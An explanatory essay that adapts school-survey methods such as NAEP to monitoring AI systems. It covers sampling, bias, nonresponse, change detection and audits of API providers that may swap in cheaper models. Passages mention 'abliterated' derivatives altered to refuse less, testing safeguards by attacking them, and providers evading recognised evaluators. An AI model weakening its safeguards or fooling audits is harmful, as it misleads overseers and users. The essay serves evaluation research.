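# Measuring AI capability and safety by sampling and independent testing

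## What sample-based monitoring is and how it differs from a pass-or-fail test

Sample-based monitoring means measuring part of a large group at regular intervals to learn about the whole group. The results are levels (how the group stands now) and trends (how that has changed since last time), and individual members do not pass or fail. Governments track employment this way, by surveying a sample of people and firms each month. Researchers can do the same with AI systems. They can draw a sample of the systems in use, the tasks people give them, or the conversations people have with them, test it, and repeat the process a year later.

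Most AI tests inform a decision about a single system. A developer tests a model to decide whether to release it, a certifying body to decide whether it meets a standard, and a hospital to decide whether to buy it. Somebody stands to gain or lose by the result, and testing specialists call these consequences the stakes of the test. A certifier needs a precise result for that one system and a cut-off to compare it with, and can ignore every other system on the market. A surveyor instead makes a claim about a population, meaning a full set of systems, tasks or uses. The surveyor can use rough measurements of each member, because chance errors tend to cancel out over a sample, but has to make sure that the sample resembles the population.

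### How the United States surveys its schoolchildren

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a useful model because Congress separated monitoring from judging by law. The head of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal statistical agency, runs NAEP through contractors. Under the governing statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, NAEP's purpose is to measure achievement fairly and accurately and to report trends. The statute requires random sampling, and tests of reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 every two years. A separate long-term assessment follows pupils aged 9, 13 and 17.

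NCES's *Select Participants* describes how the agency samples pupils. It starts with a list of public schools and a list of private schools. These lists are the sampling frames, so a school missing from them cannot be selected. Staff group the schools by type of location and by racial and ethnic composition, order them by past achievement, and draw from each group, giving larger schools a higher chance of selection. They then pick pupils at random within each selected school. NCES deliberately samples some groups of schools more heavily than their numbers warrant to get reliable results for them, then corrects for this with weights, so that a pupil who had half the usual chance of selection counts double. If fewer than 85% of the sampled schools take part, NCES does not report the results.

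No pupil receives a NAEP score. Each one answers only a fraction of the questions (a design known as matrix sampling), too few to measure one pupil's performance well. By law, federal officials may not use NAEP data to rank or evaluate individual pupils or teachers, or to reward or punish pupils, teachers, schools or districts. They must keep data on individual pupils and schools confidential, and they may not use the assessment to influence a state's curriculum. The stakes are therefore low, but NCES does publish results for whole states, and poor results can embarrass a governor.

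The public sees average scores and how they change over time. According to K-12 Dive, average reading scores in grades 4 and 8 in 2024 were 5 points lower than in 2019 and 2 points lower than in 2022, while mathematics scores had fallen since 2019 by 3 points in grade 4 and 8 points in grade 8. On the long-term assessment of June 2026, 9-year-olds had improved in both subjects and 13-year-olds had stayed level, according to Education Week's *At Long Last, Reading Scores for Younger Students May Be Rising* (2026).

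### A check on the tests that count

Every state also runs its own tests, and those have consequences. Federal law requires states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and to identify their weakest schools. But each state sets its own standard of proficiency, so a pupil who passes in one state might fail in another.

NCES gets round this by placing each state's standard on the NAEP scale. If 60% of a state's fourth-graders reach "proficient" on the state reading test, NCES finds the NAEP score that 60% of fourth-graders there reached or exceeded, and treats that score as equivalent to the state's standard. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, the grade 4 reading standard was in NAEP's Basic band in 46 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia). It was below Basic in Iowa, Maine and Virginia, and in the Proficient band only in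 Massachusetts and Rhode Island. So "proficient" on a state report usually means something closer to NAEP's Basic. NCES warns against reading this as a judgment on the states, because the tests differ in content and purpose and NCES does not claim that its own levels are more valid.

Oklahoma's 2024 reading scores show why an outside measure is useful. The state reported that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen 24 points since 2022. FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* reports that officials had lowered the standard and did not disclose this when they released the scores. A local news organization obtained state records showing that, under the old standard, the 2024 results would have matched or fallen slightly below those of 2023. State officials could change the standard for their own test, but not for NAEP.

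Several features make NAEP suitable for this work. Its scale is the same everywhere, and the people who run it are not responsible for the schools. NCES can keep questions it plans to reuse secret for ten years, or longer if the trend data need the protection. No school gains money or avoids a penalty through its NAEP result, so teachers have little reason to drill for the test, which limits score inflation (a rise in scores without a matching rise in what pupils know). States with bad results also cannot withdraw. NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* attributes the whole comparison to Congress's requirement that states take part. Participation remains voluntary for individual pupils, schools and districts.

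A sample survey cannot replace a test of each member. In *Which of the Following Approaches to State Testing Works for U.S. Schools?*, Lynn Olson and Thomas Toch of the think tank FutureEd want states to consider testing samples of pupils, because they think one test cannot both hold schools to account and guide the teaching of each child. Chad Aldeman and Dale Chu answer that parents would lose their one objective report on their own child. They compare sampling to testing wastewater for Covid, which gives a fair idea of how much virus is in a town but cannot show whether a given resident is contagious. They also criticize "misNAEPery", the habit of eyeballing NAEP trends and crediting or blaming some policy for them.

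The wastewater comparison applies fairly well to AI. A survey might find that chatbots as a group leak private data less often than they did a year ago, but a hospital would still have to test the one it plans to buy. A legislature, in turn, could learn nothing about the rest of the market from the hospital's test, however careful it was. Monitoring therefore supplements certification and provides a way to check it, but cannot replace it.

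### What to sample and what to measure

The unit to sample is obvious in a school survey, but with AI there are at least three. A surveyor can sample systems (such as the customer-service chatbots on sale in a country), tasks (such as the programming jobs a software firm might hand to a model) or real uses (such as the conversations that took place last month). A result for one does not transfer to another. For example, a model that solves nine in ten of the sampled tasks may fail far more often in use if people mostly bring it the kind of task it fails.

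Before drawing a sample, surveyors have to fix the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. "How safe chatbots are" is too vague to be an estimand, but they could estimate "the share of chatbots on sale in Canada in March that give out a customer's address to a stranger who asks for it." Builders of AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) often skip this step. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, about 22% of which were published without a definition of what they measured.

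Testers need to take the same care in defining the property under test. For computer attacks, capability means whether a model can write working attack code at all. To measure it, the tester should look for the model's best performance, if necessary with the protective filters switched off. Propensity is the model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as attacking systems that nobody asked it to touch, and should be tested under ordinary conditions without coaxing. Safeguards determine how much effort a malicious user needs to get the code out of a model that is supposed to refuse, and the tester measures this by attacking them. A single "safety score" would hide the difference between a highly capable, well-guarded model and a mediocre, poorly guarded one.

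The parallel with schools is closest for capability. Truong and colleagues, who work at Stanford on applying educational testing methods to AI, deliberately exclude safety evaluation from their framework because the right response there depends on context and values, unlike the answer to a sum. Sampling can still measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but somebody first has to decide what to forbid, and two surveys with different rules will produce different rates for the same model.

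### Chance error and bias

Imagine a country with 600,000 customer-service chatbots. A public register lists 500,000 of them, and 300,000 of those (60%) pass a simple privacy test. The 100,000 unregistered chatbots, which firms built for themselves, all fail it. The true pass rate is 300,000 out of 600,000, or 50%, so a sample drawn only from the register would tend to overstate it.

A surveyor who knows none of this draws 400 chatbots at random from the register and finds that 240 pass, which is 60%. Another draw of 400 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* it is

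$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 55.2% to 64.8%. If the surveyor repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the pass rate of the chatbots on the register.

The register's pass rate is 60% and the country's is 50%. That 10-point gap is bias, an error that pushes every sample in the same direction. The table shows what happens as the sample grows, assuming for simplicity that each sample has a pass rate of 60%. Its last column combines the bias and the standard error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

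| Chatbots sampled | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 11.1 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 55.2% to 64.8% | 10.3 |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 57.6% to 62.4% | 10.1 |
| 6,400 | 0.6 | 58.8% to 61.2% | 10.0 |

Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged. By the last row, the surveyor has a very narrow interval around the wrong number. This is arguably worse than the first row, where the interval was at least wide enough to give the surveyor reason for caution. NAEP's two school lists and its 85% rule guard against this kind of bias, which testing more pupils would not correct.

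Like an incomplete list, faulty scoring is a source of bias. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of mathematical reasoning, contain errors such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. For one question, the scoring accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When researchers removed the faulty items, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second place among eleven models from early 2025 or before. A larger benchmark with the same share of faulty items would have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

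### Who does the testing

People who work on standards classify testers by their relation to the product. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own system. In second-party testing, a customer tests it, as when a bank tries out an assistant before signing a contract. A third-party evaluator does not build, buy or sell the system. The federal agency behind NAEP is roughly a third party to the schools. A state education department that sets the test, chooses the pass mark and is accountable for the results is much closer to a first party. Oklahoma in 2024 is an example of how that arrangement can go wrong.

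Some third parties in AI are government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. AISI tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and for the risk of misuse. Non-profits such as METR and RAND publish testing methods, and METR also runs its own tests. Commercial evaluators test systems for private clients, and academic groups like the one at Stanford work mostly on the science of measurement.

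Government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network has written guidance and run joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom of how well models follow safety rules in different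 languages.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in 2026. It advises third-party evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a benchmark, to tune their prompts on different questions from those they use for the final result, and to report standard errors or confidence intervals. It covers only automated tests, largely of capability, and leaves out propensity, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results. It also takes the choice of model as given, so it offers little guidance on how to sample models for a survey of a whole market. The network's members will turn next to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

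None of this gives outside evaluators the guaranteed access that Congress gave NAEP, whose reading and mathematics tests an American state cannot drop out of because its results look bad. AISI's early access to the most advanced models has depended on the goodwill of the companies and, for a while, on that of a foreign government. The Trump administration for a time asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the administration had reversed that request, in an account carried by The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

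## Choosing which AI systems to test

A surveyor has to decide which systems the result will be about before asking any company for access. The narrowest choice is the frontier, the few most capable models at a given time, which AISI follows in its report on trends. A survey of all models in use would also include the cheap and older models behind many customer-service chatbots. A surveyor worried about misuse might concentrate on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and modify. Any claim about the most capable AI in existence would also have to cover models that companies run but have never released.

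A survey of "frontier" systems needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. A survey of the top four would therefore include no open-weight models, but they would make up half the population in a survey of the top eight. The surveyor should set the cut-off rule before looking at any results.

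The population also needs a date. In June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). A survey of models in use would have included Fable 5 one week and excluded it the next.

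### What counts as one system

Customers usually get a particular version of a model with some level of reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers), perhaps with web search or other tools, and with filters that block some requests. A model with four effort levels, tools on or off, and two filter settings has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. If the surveyor counts each one as a system, that model gets 16 times the weight of a model with only one. It is simpler to count the model once, test it in the configuration most customers get, and report other configurations separately. The record of each test should include the version, date, effort level, tools, safeguards and the company serving the model.

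Some products combine several models. Mozilla notes that the index scores for two closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, measure deployed systems in which a fallback model can handle some requests. Such scores are useful to customers but are a poor guide to what the main model can do alone.

Open-weight models are harder to count because other people publish altered copies. Some copies are quantized, which means their weights are stored at lower numerical precision so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Others are altered to refuse fewer requests, and their makers call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lists these copies beside the originals. In late October 2026, its *Models* page showed 7.52 million downloads for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 1.73 million for one uncensored derivative. A survey of only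 official releases would miss that derivative, even though it had nearly a quarter as many downloads as the original.

The size of even one model family depends on how its models are counted. In a March report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. iXBT's *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам, и стала самой загружаемой* (2026) reports that by August Hugging Face's count was 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000.

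### Why there is no complete list

No complete register of AI systems exists, so testers have to compile a sampling frame from several sources. Developers' price lists cover the closed models on sale. Hugging Face covers many open-weight models, but its statistics leave out private deployments, requests through an API (which lets one program use another) and models on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Models that a company uses only internally appear on no public list.

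An AI system can be heavily used without outsiders knowing who developed it. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens (word fragments) each model processes. Its fifth most used model in June 2026 was "Owl Alpha", with 11 trillion tokens. @IT reports that the public learned only on 30 June that Owl Alpha was LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan. Until then, a surveyor could have tested the model but not classified it by developer or country.

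A curated list is easier to handle. The *Artifacts Hub*, run by Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, lists 817 models from 270 organisations. But its editors pick "the models that matter", so a survey drawn from it would describe their selection and probably miss most of the obscure modified versions. Combining lists improves coverage, but unless the surveyor removes duplicates, a model on two lists has two chances of being selected.

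### Three million models, mostly unused

Hugging Face had just over 930,000 models in September 2024, according to *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), and its counter showed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. Most attract little interest. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected details of every public model on 28 February 2026 and found 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB in size. Only 66,909 of these, about 7%, had two or more "likes" from users. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 2.24% of about 2.56 million models were linked to an application that the public can try on the site.

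*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of downloads, and uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It found that the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, 2,875 different models in all, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March report gives the same percentage for the "top 200" models overall, which looks like a misreading of the study. A surveyor who relied on the report would test 200 models, believing they covered half of all downloads.

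More recent figures are even more lopsided. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that 1.5% of repositories (each a model's page and files) account for 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In March, Hugging Face put the share of models below 200 downloads at about half, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Downloads were already concentrated in 2024, when *The AI Community Building the Future?* reported that 1% of models had 99% of downloads.

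Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. They overstate the use of some old models because developers' automated tests download them repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by counting one download per user per day and, for some analyses, excluding models more than a year old. Downloads understate use when a company downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers. *The ATOM Report* (2026) acknowledges both errors but finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available. Likes are a poor substitute, since Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and downloads.

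A filter that suits one study can be wrong for another. Wu and colleagues excluded models less than 180 days old because new models have not had time to become popular. That removed 733,656 models, more than a quarter of those on the site. A safety survey with the same filter would miss every model released in the past six months.

### Random, stratified and size-proportional samples

In a simple random sample, every system on the list has the same chance of selection. A tester who sampled Hugging Face this way would spend nearly the whole budget on models that hardly anyone uses. If 1.5% of models receive almost all the downloads, a random sample of 400 would contain about six of those models.

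Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing separately from each of several groups, or strata, as NCES does with schools. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), a study of documentation on Hugging Face, sorted models into bins by number of downloads, with each bin ten times as wide as the last, and took 20 models from each. It left out models with no downloads and models with more than 100,000, but a safety survey would need to include them. A surveyor can also stratify by developer, country, type of task or whether someone has modified the model, although *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that some of the site's labels are unreliable. For example, older models all have the same filled-in creation date.

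Size-proportional sampling gives heavily used systems a higher chance of selection, as NAEP does with large schools. The crudest version is to test only the most used systems. *Model Hubs and Beyond*, for example, tested the 500 most downloaded models for judging whether a text is positive or negative. This takes little work and covers heavy use well, but it yields no estimate for the models below the cutoff.

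The choice of design depends on what the surveyor wants to average. As an invented example, a market has 2,050 models in three groups. A model's unsafe-answer rate is the share of questions in a standard test set that it answers unsafely.

| Group | Models | Unsafe-answer rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 10 | 2% | 80% |
| Mid-range | 40 | 6% | 15% |
| Small and modified | 2,000 | 20% | 5% |

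Counting every model equally gives

$$\bar r_{\text{model}} = \frac{10 \times 2\% + 40 \times 6\% + 2000 \times 20\%}{2050} \approx 19.6\%$$

while weighting each group by its use gives

$$\bar r_{\text{use}} = 0.80 \times 2\% + 0.15 \times 6\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 3.5\%$$

The 19.6% measures how unsafe a typical model on the list is, which matters to a site deciding what to host. A health ministry would care more about the 3.5%, which estimates how often a typical user gets an unsafe answer. This estimate depends on the assumptions that use is spread evenly within each group and that people ask questions like those in the test. To avoid the second assumption, the surveyor would have to sample real conversations.

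Neither average is very useful for assessing deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack will look for the model most likely to provide it, so the third group may matter far more than its 5% share suggests.

The average can also change because use shifts between models, even if every model behaves as before. For example, if the frontier models' share of use fell to 70% and the small models' share rose to 15%, the per-use figure would rise from 3.5% to 5.3%. Surveyors should therefore publish the rates for each group along with the overall figure.

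### Testing every frontier system and sampling the rest

Suppose the surveyor can afford to test 200 of the 2,050 models. A simple random sample would contain one frontier model on average, and there is about a 36% chance that it would contain none. The surveyor would then have no data on 80% of use. It makes more sense to test all 10 frontier models and all 40 mid-range ones, then draw the other 150 at random from the remaining 2,000. The overall estimate is the sum of each group's average rate times its weight *W*, which is either its share of models or its share of use. Its standard error is

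$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{s_h^2}{n_h}}$$

where group *h* has *N* models, the surveyor tests *n* of them, and *s* is the standard deviation of the rates within the group. When the surveyor tests a whole group, *n* equals *N* and the group adds nothing to the error. If the small models' rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (also invented), the standard error is about 0.06 points for the per-use figure and 1.1 points for the per-model figure. This covers only the error from choosing systems. Each model's score has an error of its own, because the test contains a limited number of questions.

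Size-proportional sampling leads to much the same design. Each frontier model has 8% of all use, so with a budget of 50 tests a proportional draw would select it four times on average. One test is enough for this purpose, so the surveyor includes each frontier model once, with certainty. Spreading the other 40 tests over the remaining use gives each mid-range model a 75% chance of selection and each small model a 0.5% chance, which yields about 30 mid-range and 10 small models. That sample is reasonable for the per-use figure but bad for the per-model figure, because each of the 10 small models would have to represent 200 small models.

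Another reason to test every frontier model is that governments often want to know whether any model can do some dangerous thing, such as break into a bank's network without help. A sample that missed the most capable model could give the wrong answer. Testing frontier models is expensive, but there are few of them.

### When developers decline to take part

Everything so far assumes that the surveyor can test the systems selected. If participation is voluntary, developers who expect bad results have a reason to refuse. The resulting bias is

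$$\text{bias} = (1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{in}} - \bar r_{\text{out}})$$

where *p* is the share of selected systems that take part and the two averages are the rates of those that take part and those that do not.

In another invented case, the surveyor selects 50 systems. The 35 that take part have an average unsafe-answer rate of 4%, and the 15 that stay out would have averaged 12%, so the true average is 6.4% and the survey is 2.4 points too low. In practice the surveyor does not know the 12%. Without any assumption about the missing systems, the true average could be anywhere from 2.8% (if they never gave an unsafe answer) to 32.8% (if they always did). Inviting more willing developers would not narrow that range unless it raised the participation rate. Weighting the participants more heavily helps only if the missing systems resemble the participants in the same group, and a developer's refusal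 is some reason to doubt that they do. Under NAEP's 85% rule, this survey, with 70% participation, would not be published.

Many developers can also refuse at once. If every American company had complied when the Trump administration asked them not to share unreleased models with AISI, the institute would have lost most of its pre-release frontier sample. Once a system is on sale, though, the surveyor can buy access like any other customer and does not need the developer to agree to take part.

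### When the tested model is not the one in use

An evaluator with early access usually tests a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. The developer may train the model further or change its filters before launch, in which case the published result describes a different system from the one customers use. To detect this, the evaluator should save the checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts and give the released version the same prompts. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should repeat the main tests.

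Developers and hosting companies can also change a model after release without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect such changes. For more than four months, the researchers sent a short request every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from ten providers. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its first token and flagged a change when these moved far outside their usual range. On a benchmark of small, known changes, the method scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of about $0.14 a year. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed at the real endpoints, so they could only report suspected changes and ask some of the providers about them.

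The method works only where the provider reveals those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead looks for prompts that produce different answers when repeated, because a small change in the model visibly shifts the mix of answers. The paper reports accuracy comparable to methods that use the probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only test. A surveyor can use either method to decide when to test again, but neither shows whether the new version is more or less safe.

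### Checking which model a provider serves

Many companies host the same open-weight model, and a host can save money by running a quantized copy or a cheaper model under the advertised name. An evaluator who tests the model through one host may therefore publish a score that is actually for a quantized copy or a different model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical question. They collected answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a reference copy of the weights, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

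$$\text{MMD} = E[k(\text{ref},\text{ref}')] + E[k(\text{API},\text{API}')] - 2E[k(\text{ref},\text{API})]$$

where *k* measures how many positions two answers to the same prompt have in common and *E* is an average over pairs. Suppose two reference answers match at 24% of positions on average, two API answers also match at 24%, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 18% (invented figures). The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.36 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same model it would be close to zero. To see whether 0.12 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and check how often the shuffled distance is as large.

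With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median detection rate for altered models was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. It flagged 11 of the endpoints. Perplexity's version of one model differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

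An endpoint may be flagged without any cheating, because honest hosts also change a model's output, for instance by adding a default instruction or penalizing repetition. A fair test has to allow these changes, which makes it harder to detect when a host has substituted another model, especially if it does so for only some of the answers.

The company TokenRhythm Technologies tackles this problem in *API-TAIL* (2026). For each answer, the auditor computes how improbable it is under the advertised model, compared with what that model would normally produce:

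$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s* is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and *H* and *σ*² are the expected value and variance of *s*. The auditor adjusts only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, until the whole batch's scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest changes, which shift all the answers together. Individual answers from another model still stand out, so the auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the count with the number that honest configurations produce.

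TokenRhythm tested its method on 26 honest endpoints and found a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it detected nothing. TokenRhythm also adapted two earlier tests, including Model Equality Testing, and calibrated them to pass the same honest configurations. The calibrated tests had no power to detect 10% substitution. An independent repeat would be useful because TokenRhythm was comparing its own method with its rivals'.

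Even a good test produces many false accusations if cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints serve a different model from the one advertised, and a test catches 69% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It would correctly flag about seven endpoints and wrongly flag four or five. A surveyor should test flagged endpoints again with new prompts before dropping them or naming the provider.

These comparisons need a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, the surveyor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the best available reference is usually the developer's own service or a sample of earlier answers, so a developer that serves an altered model to everyone would pass the comparison. *API-TAIL* cannot use either of these references, because computing its scores requires the weights.

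### Buying access anonymously

A provider that recognizes an evaluator can run the tests on the genuine model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Evaluators can guard against this by buying access as ordinary customers, using accounts and payment details that do not identify them, and by spreading the tests over several accounts and days.

The requests also have to look ordinary. Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which a provider could learn to spot. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* partly to avoid such patterns. It takes one answer per prompt from the provider and compares it with typically 100 answers from a local copy. *API-TAIL* also needs only one answer per prompt, and some of its trials used the providers' default settings and everyday prompts. Its API charges were under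 $0.16 for 200 requests, so a surveyor could afford to repeat the check throughout a survey.

An evaluator who buys access anonymously, as an ordinary customer, cannot switch off a closed model's filters to measure its full capability or test a model that the company has not released. For those tests, the evaluator needs an agreement with the developer, who will then know who is testing.

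## Deciding what consequences the results should have

Before testing anything, a surveyor should decide how much developers will stand to gain or lose from the results. This decision also affects the survey's accuracy, because people with a stake in a number tend to try to influence it.

Two scholars described the problem in the 1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a government relies on a social statistic for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the statistic and distort the activity behind it. This is now called Campbell's law. If officials judge a school by its test scores,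 the scores stop being a reliable guide to what its pupils know, as Goodhart's law predicts. The teaching also suffers, as Campbell's law predicts, for example because teachers drop history to make time for practice tests.

Teachers can raise scores without improving what pupils know in general. They can move teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones, coach pupils on the format of the questions, or cheat. Where a state counts only the share of pupils who pass, they can also concentrate on those just below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60, raising a pupil's score from 58 to 61 improves the school's result, but raising another's from 20 to 50 does not. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list all of these among the unintended effects of holding schools to account by their scores. They also repeat a warning to anyone reusing an existing test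 that evidence it was accurate when little depended on the scores does not show it will stay accurate once the scores have consequences.

### State tests against NAEP

Nobody can detect score inflation by looking at the inflated scores. Researchers need a second test of the same subject that teachers have no reason to prepare for, and in the United States they usually use NAEP. Since the two tests have different scales, researchers convert the gains on each into effect sizes:

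$$d = \frac{\text{later mean} - \text{earlier mean}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

For scale, a well-known trial of smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading by about 0.25.

In the 1990s Kentucky tied money for teachers and penalties for schools to a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Scores rose so much that RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* examined whether pupils had really learned more. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers credited the early gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Kentucky's NAEP scores rose only slightly in most categories, and by less than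 other states' scores, according to the Hoover Institution's openly hostile *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*. Its scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed flat through the decade. Education Week (1998) reported that reviewers were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the system.

Texas is a closer comparison. Its test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), had high stakes. Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes what they were paid. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions looked much like them.

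In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared Texas fourth-graders in 1994 with those in 1998. On NAEP reading, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations and pupils of colour 0.15, about the same as in the rest of the country. On TAAS reading, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Texas clearly beat the nation on NAEP only in fourth-grade mathematics, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43, and even there the TAAS gains were much larger.

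The two tests showed opposite trends in racial gaps. On NAEP reading in 1998, the average white fourth-grader in Texas scored one standard deviation above the average black fourth-grader, and the gap had grown slightly since 1994. On TAAS the gap was about half as large and shrinking quickly. It may have shrunk partly because the test was too easy, which left pupils who already answered nearly everything correctly little room to improve.

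Klein and colleagues also had results from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these other tests tended to do well on the rest, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlation between schools' averages on TAAS mathematics and on the other mathematics test was only 0.02. The 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not representative of the state, so Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

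Some writers dispute the charge of inflation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replies that pupils will improve more on a test written for their state's curriculum than on a general one. This could explain a good part of the difference in gains, but it is harder to see why it would make a gap shrink on one test and grow on the other. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects more fundamentally that many writers have little evidence for blaming inflation on high stakes. It argues that if they were right, inflation should be worst in the grades closest to a high-stakes event such as a graduation exam. It is reasonable to ask for this kind of evidence. A comparison with NAEP can show that gains on one test did not carry over to another, but because no state assigned its stakes at random, the comparison alone cannot separate coaching from other causes.

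*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that the pattern has nevertheless lasted. It compared changes in state test scores with changes in NAEP scores from 2009 to 2024, using 750 cases in which a state had kept its test and pass marks the same. Over two years, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. Earlier studies found a difference of about 0.08 in 26 states between 2003 and 2005 and in four states in the 1990s. If a difference of 0.05 every two years continued for ten years, it would add up to 0.25, as much as the gain from smaller classes in Tennessee.

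NAEP has a weakness of its own, which is noise. A state's result in one subject and grade typically rests on about 1,750 pupils. reardon and colleagues estimate the reliability of two-year NAEP trends at 0.49, meaning that only about half the variation between states' observed trends is real. The best guess of a state's true trend is therefore closer to the average than its observed trend:

$$\text{best guess} = \text{average trend} + 0.49 \times (\text{observed trend} - \text{average trend})$$

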